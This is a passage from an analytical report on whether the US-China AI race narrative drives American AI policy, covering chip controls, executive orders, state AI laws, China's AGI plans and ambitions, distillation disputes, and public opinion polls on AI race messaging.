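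The two readings predict different things.

| | If the narrative moves decisions | If it only justifies them |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials hear the argument, then change course | Officials choose a course, then cite the race |
| Channels | They use the argument in private too | They use it mainly in speeches and in the opening lines of orders |
| Outcomes | Policy does what the narrative asks, even when powerful interests object | Policy follows interests and events, and officials attach the narrative to the result |

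The race narrative can partly change policy and partly justify it. A president who already wants to cut regulation still needs votes in Congress and a public explanation, and the narrative can help with both. It then helps officials achieve more of their aims without changing those aims. Samm Sacks describes this kind of influence when she calls it an "open secret" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

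Strong evidence of influence would show that the race argument reached policymakers before they made their decision, and that other explanations fit the record less well. If the record fits influence and later justification about equally well, the evidence is weak.

### What became of the AGI Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) requested a Manhattan Project for AGI in terms specific enough to compare with what followed. The request is the first of the report's 32 recommendations, which all 12 commissioners approved. It calls for Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. The commission did not specify how the project would run. In Axios' *U.S.-China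 commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said it would need contracts with AI companies, but "we sort of left that to the executive branch."

The executive branch soon took up the phrase. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright went to Oak Ridge, one of the original Manhattan Project sites, for a session with OpenAI employees and more than 1,000 government scientists. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). That July, he called the AI race "the second Manhattan project" in a social media post, according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*.

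Wright's department had its own reasons to like the comparison, because it descends from the Manhattan Project and still runs the project's laboratories. It was also looking for a role in AI before the commission reported. A month before the commission's report, Poneman (2024) argued in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the analogy with the bomb "breaks down rather quickly" but that some institutions left over from the project would suit AI. The Biden administration had proposed a similar programme of AI for science, which never got beyond planning.

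Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 opens with references to both the Manhattan Project and a race for "global technology dominance". It never mentions AGI, and the programme it created has little in common with the commission's.

| | What the commission asked for | What the order created |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To race to AGI and acquire it | To speed up scientific discovery with AI |
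| Money | New funds from Congress, with multiyear contracts | Whatever Congress makes available |
| Priority for supplies | The highest defence rating | None |
| Main participants | AI, cloud and data centre companies | The Energy Department's laboratories, with companies and universities as partners |

Genesis also started with little new money. IFP, a Washington think tank that supports the programme, counts $320 million in awards for a shared computing and data platform and $294 million on offer for research in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. Most of this money came from the Energy Department's regular budget. The 26 research challenges were largely based on projects already under way at the laboratories, and IFP contrasts them with the Manhattan Project's single goal. In his 2027 budget, Trump requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support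 Genesis. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* describes this as money moved from the department's Office of Science and notes that the House spending bill did not fund the new office.

The programme has grown since. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed contributions from more than 15 agencies to work on problems from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapon parts. It did not say how much of the $5 billion was new. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reports that the administration was also asking Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, which is an odd request if it believes it is racing for scientific leadership.

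In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) called the Manhattan label "little more than a political rallying point". Li works at a Chinese think tank and may have reason to play down an American programme, but the budget figures also support this view. There is no evidence here that the narrative produced a state AGI project, and only weak evidence that it helped launch Genesis, which the department had other reasons to want. The US government might still be pursuing AGI through private companies, so the lack of a state project doesn't show that officials rejected the goal.

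### One race, two chip policies

The Biden administration's October 2022 chip controls are better evidence that the race narrative influences policy. According to Transformer, Eric Schmidt's AI commission had called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021, and Jason Matheny, one of its commissioners, was among the people behind the new rules. The official reasoning also changed before the policy did. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible."

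The controls also reduced sales for Nvidia and other powerful American companies, so the policy wasn't merely following business interests. The main rival explanation is that the government was worried about China's army. The Commerce Department justified the controls by pointing to Chinese weapons and surveillance, and military concerns alone might have led the government to restrict chips. Officials who thought any Chinese company might share its chips with the army would have wanted a ban this broad. But Sullivan's demand for the largest possible lead goes further than keeping chips out of Chinese weapons.

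Officials seem to have reasoned the same way in private. Axios wrote in a January 2025 column that private talks with senior Biden officials always came back to China, and that the officials had calculated every move to keep China from winning. This counts against the idea that the race was only a public excuse, but it isn't decisive. The officials were talking to journalists in their last weeks in office, when they had a reason to make four years of separate decisions sound like one plan. Minutes of a 2022 meeting would be better evidence.

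Taken together, this is strong evidence that the broad race narrative, about keeping a technological lead, shaped the controls. The evidence that the AGI version did so is much weaker. Some of the people behind the rules had thought about AGI for years, but most of Washington began to take it seriously only after ChatGPT appeared, a month after the controls.

The Trump administration used the same race narrative to justify selling chips. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. David Sacks had argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to make its own.

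The race narrative can't explain by itself why a government chose a ban or a sale, because it supports both. Biden's officials pictured a race to AGI, while several of Trump's advisers pictured a race for market share, and that difference might explain the choice. The advisers' view could have shaped the policy if they held it before Nvidia lobbied them, but if they adopted it afterward, it may have been a convenient way to agree with Nvidia. The public record does not settle which came first. Neither version of the race accounts for the 25 percent share, so money probably mattered too. The evidence that the narrative caused this decision is weak.

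### A veto that did not mention China

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A campaign website funded by Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose the bill, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The order of events suggests influence, but Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a risky setting. He worried about holding back innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

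If the argument about China had persuaded Newsom, he would probably have used it, because it would have sounded patriotic and annoyed few voters. A governor might prefer not to say that investors had lobbied him, but Newsom had no such motive to hide a concern about China. The veto therefore provides no evidence that the race narrative influenced him. It fits better with an older argument about jobs and companies, which the industry could have made without any foreign rival.

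### The AI Action Plan

Trump's repeal of President Biden's AI order shows how an official can cite the AI race to justify a decision already made. Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 model had proved Trump right, but Trump revoked the order on the same day that DeepSeek released the model. The Republican platform had already promised the repeal in July 2024. Its argument, which did not involve China, was that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

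The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is harder to judge. It starts from the premise of a race for global dominance and recommends removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. OpenAI had asked for several of these measures in March, using the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that Google also told the White House that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global AI competition.

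But the administration had plenty of other reasons to want such a plan. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", an argument that doesn't depend on competition with China. Several of Trump's AI advisers came from technology investment or still held technology investments, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had each given $1 million to his inauguration fund. Those gifts were small for companies of that size and for a fund that raised $239 million, so they are better evidence of good relations with the White House than of bought policy.

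The plan is weak evidence that the race narrative influenced policy, since an administration that disliked regulation and was friendly with technology companies would probably have written much the same document anyway. Stronger evidence would be a measure in the plan that its authors had opposed, or never considered, until they heard the race argument. There is no such measure in the public record.

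### The order Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alarmed bankers with its ability to find flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would let companies voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before releasing them. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony.

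Trump explained why he backed off an AI executive order by saying, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks, who had left the White House in March, had called Trump that day, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called too. Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that he purportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and hand China the lead.

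Other explanations soon appeared. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites some sources who said that several chief executives could not attend the signing. And when the economic adviser Kevin Hassett had suggested licensing AI models the way the government approves drugs, Trump's chief of staff responded with the free-market objection that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

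The calls probably caused the delay. A general dislike of regulation can't explain the timing, because Trump presumably disliked it just as much the day before, when he planned to sign. But Sacks made several arguments, including that a future administration could make the review compulsory, and nobody has reported which one persuaded Trump. Trump's public explanation doesn't settle this, because he would have cited China whether the race argument changed his mind or only justified his decision. The interests of the industry as a whole can't explain the episode either, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order while Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies compete with them, did not.

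Trump signed a new version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found it nearly identical to the draft, except that the early-access period had fallen from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14 days, so 30 looks like a compromise. The new version also gave the commerce secretary a say, after agencies quarrelled over who should test the models.

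The rejected draft already had a clause ruling out compulsory licensing, so neither change addresses that fear. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), keeps the clause and does not name China. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw the result as a fundamental change from the administration's hands-off approach.

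This is fairly strong evidence that the race narrative helped delay the order, since Trump heard it in private before he changed his mind. It is weak evidence that the narrative shaped the order's content, because companies would want a shorter review, which slows developers less, whether or not China was catching up. Mythos, an event that gave officials a reason for more oversight, seems to have mattered more in the end.

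### Where the narrative lost

The narrative has also failed when well-funded supporters used it openly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In August Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

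Three large states passed AI safety laws anyway. In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of advanced AI to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

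These laws are good evidence that the narrative can't stop state regulation by itself, but they don't show that it had no effect. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required safety testing before release. Legislators may have asked for less partly to answer the charge that they were helping China, but Newsom's objections to SB 1047 could explain the change just as well. Drafts, amendments and the recollections of legislators' staff might show which mattered more.

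In Washington, the race narrative has been more effective against a slowdown than against oversight. By September 2026, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety. Trump refused, largely because he saw AI as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The companies had themselves spent years telling officials about the race. His refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that he cites China simply to please the leading AI companies. But it is weak evidence that the narrative decided the matter, because other companies and investors gained from speed, and Trump and his allies also dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

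Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

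In the strict race narrative, any slowing down means losing. Trump's condition is looser, because it would allow guardrails that slightly reduced America's lead. The narrative may therefore limit federal oversight without preventing it, which would explain why both the June order and the September accord are voluntary. The evidence for this is weak, since a president who simply disliked regulation would also prefer voluntary measures. A better test would be whether Trump accepted a binding rule that China had also adopted. If he did, fear of falling behind was probably his real objection to binding rules, but if he still refused, the race was probably an excuse.

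## Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

Fear of falling behind China is a good reason to refuse binding rules on AI only if China is trying to get ahead. That depends on which race people mean and whether "China" means its government or its companies.

China is competing to put AI to use. Its AI+ Initiative, issued by the State Council in August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian summary of a Foreign Policy article, notes that nobody is sure what those percentages measure. China also wants users abroad. According to Brookings, its models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community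 for the BRICS group of emerging economies. But supporting the strict race narrative would require evidence that China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first.

### What the national plans say

The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Like China's Internet+ plan of 2015, it is meant to spread a technology through existing industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* joked that the name means AI plus "literally anything but AGI".

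China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026 and running to 2030, mentions AGI, but cautiously, encouraging the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". In DigiChina's collection of expert responses, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the writer Johanna Costigan points out that the government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI. Officials seem to regard AGI as something for researchers to explore over several years rather than an urgent goal.

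Translation makes the documents harder to interpret. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which might be a system that has many uses but is far less capable than a person.

This ambiguity weakens the best case on the other side, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). It argues, with some good evidence, that Chinese policy has pursued general intelligence since 2017. In 2020, for example, the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Beijing's city government promised in 2023 to explore new paths to AGI, and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025. That month, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

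The Chinese state therefore does fund AGI research. Jamestown also treats the AI+ Initiative as an AGI plan, but the passages it quotes are about scientific models, AI agents and companies built around AI. It also cites a contest in Anhui province for applications of "general AI", which drew more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up locally. The contest looks more like an attempt to attract business to the province than part of a national race to superintelligence. None of the passages Jamestown quotes sets a date for AGI or says China must reach it before the United States.

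Jamestown argues more convincingly that China does not have to choose between spreading AI and advancing it. The new Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one. The economist Martin Chorzempa, writing for DigiChina, finds that the new plan resembles Trump's AI Action Plan in several ways, including its language about winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". Chinese leaders are competing hard in AI, but their plans do not single out AGI as the goal.

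China's leaders have also begun to discuss the dangers of AI. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in July 2026 Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The Qiushi article did not call for slowing down, and taking superintelligence seriously could make a government either more careful or more eager to have it.

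### What the companies say

The evidence for a race is much stronger among Chinese companies. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The next month, NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reported that some Americans had taken notice. Experts told NBC that Wu's vision suited Alibaba's business, because he expected large AI models to run on cloud networks like the one Alibaba sells.

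DeepSeek's ambitions are harder to dismiss as advertising. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that at a closed investor meeting in May 2026, whose transcript leaked, founder Liang Wenfeng spoke of building AGI. Founders have reason to impress investors too, but DeepSeek seems to be acting on the plan. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that the company hopes to at least double the size of every department.

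Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), went further in a July 2026 letter to staff, writing that for two years the company would aim for AGI and not chase short-term profits. OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, a Korean account of the letter, says the plan includes models that write their own code, produce their own data and train themselves. Tang defines AGI as the combined intelligence of all humanity, able to make discoveries on the scale of relativity. Most Americans would call that superintelligence. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang described self-improvement as a critical path to AGI but also a source of new risks for human oversight.

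Other Chinese scientists expect a slower route. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think true AGI will have to interact with the physical world, so language models and more chips will not be enough. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that most Chinese discussion lacks the American story of one laboratory leading humanity into a new era.

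Even Chinese companies that want AGI may not be trying to build it first. Chorzempa, who thinks these companies take AGI more seriously than most experts believe, told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American laboratories' hard work on alignment and security. Yao Shunyu, a leading AI researcher at Tencent, said in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) that Chinese teams can usually reproduce a method within months once somebody has shown that it works, but that too few people will bet on an unproven one.

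Critics of the race narrative often answer these company statements by pointing to China's cautious national plans. Those plans are good evidence against the claim that the Chinese government is running a crash programme. But the US government has no AGI project of its own either, and the American race to AGI is between companies, with the government's encouragement. By the same standard, several Chinese companies are in the race, though most are following the leaders.

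### Money and computing power

Chinese companies have far less to spend than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Transformer compared it with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. Zhipu may be narrowing the gap, since its market value rose about 13-fold in the six months after it went public, which makes it easier to raise more money.

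Chips are the tighter limit. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

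Epoch AI's estimate is good evidence that China would struggle to win a race that depended on computing power, but it is little help in judging whether China wants to win. Suppose the United States had 1,000 units of computing power and put 100 in its largest site, while China had 50 and put 7 in its largest site. China's site would be only 7% as big, but it would hold 14% of China's computing power, compared with 10% for the American site. To assess intent, we would need to know what share of its computing power China devotes to training its most advanced models. Comparing the largest sites also leaves out other computing power, such as the Nvidia chips that Chinese laboratories have used in overseas data centres, according to a November report in The Business Times.

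Transformer argues that a serious state effort to build AGI would have to centralise computing power, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. But the Five-Year Plan does call for a national computing network and for exploring "ultra-large" clusters of AI chips. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant on Chinese policy, explains in DigiChina's collection that the network is meant to send work to underused data centres, so that China gets more out of the chips it has. This would share spare capacity among many customers rather than give one laboratory most of the country's best chips. The very large clusters would be more useful for training AGI, if China builds them and reserves them for that.

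Despite these limits, the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. Qian warns against reading too much into China's other advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but most of it goes to industry, and electricity can't replace missing chips. DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

### The dispute over copying

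One way to keep up with fewer chips is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, a laboratory might give an American model thousands of programming problems and train its own model on the answers. Brookings noted in early 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all reported such copying.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. The technique is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competitors. Reuters reported that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people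 familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Brookings also doubts that distillation accounts for all of the narrowing, because Chinese laboratories publish detailed reports of their own inventions, such as ways to run models with less memory.

If the accusations are true, the copying shows that Chinese companies badly want to keep up. It is weaker evidence that they plan to get ahead, since a company that relies on copying needs somebody else to build the better model first. Heavy copying would also mean that China is less able to build such models alone than it appears. But a close follower could still try to overtake if the leader paused, so Americans could still reasonably worry about a slowdown.

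### Could there be a secret programme?

A government that believed superintelligence would bring lasting dominance would have good reason to hide its work, so cautious public plans can't rule out a secret programme. But they can't be treated as evidence of one either, because then no document could count against the race narrative.

Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence of its aims than documents. After the US allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that expected the race to end within two or three years would probably have bought every chip it could get. Many of China's best models are also free for anyone to download, including Americans. Rendall and colleagues write that neither the US nor China has yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of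 the nuclear arms race.

These facts are strong evidence against an all-out sprint led by the state, but weaker evidence against a small secret project, which could borrow methods from the open laboratories. Such a project would still need chips, and hiding enough of them to train a model far ahead of the public ones would be hard unless somebody finds a method that needs much less computing power.

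### Is American policy changing what China does?

American policy has changed China's approach to chips. According to Paul Triolo in DigiChina's collection, the new Five-Year Plan is much more concerned with bottlenecks and self-reliance than the previous one, which came before the 2022 export controls. The finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage in government purchasing, and some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay as little as half price for electricity. The opinion article *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy* (Liu, 2026) argues that American containment is fuelling China's plans.

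The controls were not the only cause. Chinese governments had wanted technological independence for decades, and ChatGPT was also released between the two plans. The results have been mixed. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to the news site TechNode, but running a model for users is easier than training a leading one. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if new American rules cut off its access to chips overseas.

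So far, American pressure has made China try harder to build its own chips, but there is little sign that it has produced a state race to superintelligence. This only partly supports the argument that the race narrative is self-fulfilling. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Beijing's AI policy shifts with its view of China's relative strength, so more pressure could still change that policy.

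American companies may be doing more than American politicians to spread the race. In the July letter, Tang reasoned that leading American firms were building clusters of a million chips or more so that their models could train themselves, and made self-training one of Zhipu's goals. Tang seems to have been responding to these clusters, which would have been visible even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race.

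### What would settle it

Some changes in China's behaviour would be hard to explain without a state race to AGI.

| Sign of a state race | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state gives one laboratory or project a large share of the best chips | The plan is to share spare capacity, and to explore very large clusters |
| Beijing buys every advanced chip it can | It has limited imports of the H200 |
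| Leading laboratories stop releasing models and research | Many top models are still free to download |
| A national plan sets a date for AGI or superintelligence | The Five-Year Plan encourages exploration |

No single sign would prove that China is racing towards superintelligence. For example, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. They might do that to win a race, or because the models had become good at hacking. If the state also started moving chips and researchers into one closed project, a race would be the much more likely explanation.

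An agreement could provide evidence that China is not racing. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, though China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Letting foreign inspectors into China's largest data centres would be strong evidence that Beijing was not secretly racing there. A refusal would be much weaker evidence that it was, because a government with ordinary military secrets might refuse too.

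## What the public thinks and whether counter-messages change it

More Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is, although the best Chinese models are some months behind. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 36% of 3,488 adults said China was more advanced and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% called the two about equal, and 33% weren't sure. People in other countries also tend to think China is ahead. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and a clear majority in 11 of them put China ahead, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

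Pew's figures don't show that people who think America is losing want to race harder. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that China is ahead (43% against 30%), but less likely to say that it is extremely or very important for the United States to lead (34% against 54%).

### How the wording changes the answer

Among all adults in the Pew survey, 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. RAND seemed to find much stronger feelings in its spring 2025 survey of 2,000 members of its own panel, in which 72% rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) answers "a resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest America must win.

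Most of the gap between the two surveys comes from which answers each organisation counted in its total. Pew's total rises to 77% if "somewhat important" answers are included, and RAND's falls to about 45% if only 9s and 10s are counted.

Neither survey asked people what they would give up to lead, so the answers may overstate how much leading matters to them. People may also want both a lead and strict rules. Caridi-Doyle, also of RAND, reports very strong support among 2,000 surveyed adults for monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems.

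In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would rather have stricter rules for AI, even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Swartz is the firm's head of product and names no outside sponsor. A year earlier, the firm had found majorities both for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead and slowing China down.

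Those results are compatible. Suppose 65 out of 100 voters want to stay ahead of China and 75 want stricter rules. At least 40 of them must want both. If a pollster makes all 100 choose one, the result depends heavily on which the people who want both care about more. A majority for rules therefore doesn't mean most voters are indifferent to staying ahead of China.

To answer a forced-choice question, people also have to accept that regulation would make America lose its lead, which many critics of the race narrative deny. How bad that loss sounds depends on the wording. "Potentially ceding the lead" sounds mild, and support for regulation would probably be lower if the question said "letting the Chinese Communist Party control the most powerful AI" instead.

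The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that does research and polling on advanced AI, offered a different choice in a poll of 1,023 likely voters that it ran itself on a single day in June 2026. Its *Export Control Toplines* (2026) shows that 67% prioritized "keeping powerful AI technology away from America's enemies" and 21% prioritized helping American companies develop AI faster. In the institute's announcement, *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), its director said that voters consistently put security first. But security here means denying the technology to rivals, which many advocates of racing also want, so the 67% could easily include people who hope to beat China by restricting its chips.

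Poll answers also change when people are offered a compromise. In a 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, the institute added a middle option of developing AI with guardrails, and its spokesman told TIME that people overwhelmingly preferred it to the extremes. In the same poll, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned the poll, is a coalition of creative organisations representing people whose work AI threatens, so the result suits its campaign. The poll measured support for each opinion separately, so it can't show how many people would give up the lead to get guardrails.

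Researchers can avoid some of these problems with a conjoint experiment, in which they show people policy packages with randomly varied features and measure which features make a package more popular. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one conducted in December 2025 in seven countries, including the United States and China. People generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to self-regulation by companies, and international collaboration to national authority.

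Together, the polls are good evidence that Americans want safety rules and don't see beating China as a reason to do without them. They are weaker evidence that those opinions would last through a campaign in which voters repeatedly heard the race narrative from people they trust.

### An early test of three messages

In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) ran an early survey experiment on messages about the AI race with 2,000 American adults. The survey firm YouGov did the fieldwork, and the funders included Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

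Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. The full wording of the three messages is in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*:

- The nationalist message said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo from a White House security official about "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project".
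- The war message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, leading to catastrophic accidents. It quoted Elon Musk saying that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common humanity message repeated that warning word for word but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, or could do good if people managed it properly.

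People then rated their agreement with two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Group | Agree with more military AI | Disagree with more military AI | Average score on military AI | Agree with cooperation |
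|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 0.62 | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% |
| War | 46% | 20% | 0.43 | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.61 | 51% |

(The average scores leave out people who answered "don't know".)

Only the war message had a statistically significant effect, and only on support for military investment. The share of people who agreed fell by about three percentage points, the share who disagreed rose by six, and the average score fell by 0.19 on a scale four points wide. Zhang and Dafoe write that the message reduced agreement by 27%, which is probably a relative change in the average score rather than a drop of 27 percentage points. The fall equals 31% of the control group's score, or about 27% if people who answered "don't know" are counted as average. The phrase "slightly decreases" in the report's opening summary gives a better idea of the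 effect's size.

Even this small effect is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published answers puts the true drop anywhere from 0.04 to 0.35 points. The study also compared three messages with the control group on two statements, and with six comparisons there was roughly a one in four chance that at least one result would look significant even if none of the messages worked. The common humanity message contained the same warning as the war message but did not change support for military AI. Perhaps Musk's talk of a world war was more frightening, or Hawking's hopeful ending undid the warning, but the difference could also be due to chance.

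People who feared an arms race also did not necessarily see cooperation and military investment as alternatives. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows that the correlation between answers to the statements about these two policies was only −0.05 overall, and −0.12 among those who read the war message. A correlation of −1 would mean that people treated the policies as exact opposites. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that a better message would explain how one policy undermines the other.

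We can't tell from this study whether the race narrative works, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, and everyone read again about the need not to "fall behind" in the question about military AI. The nationalist message may have failed because its readers had already absorbed its main point.

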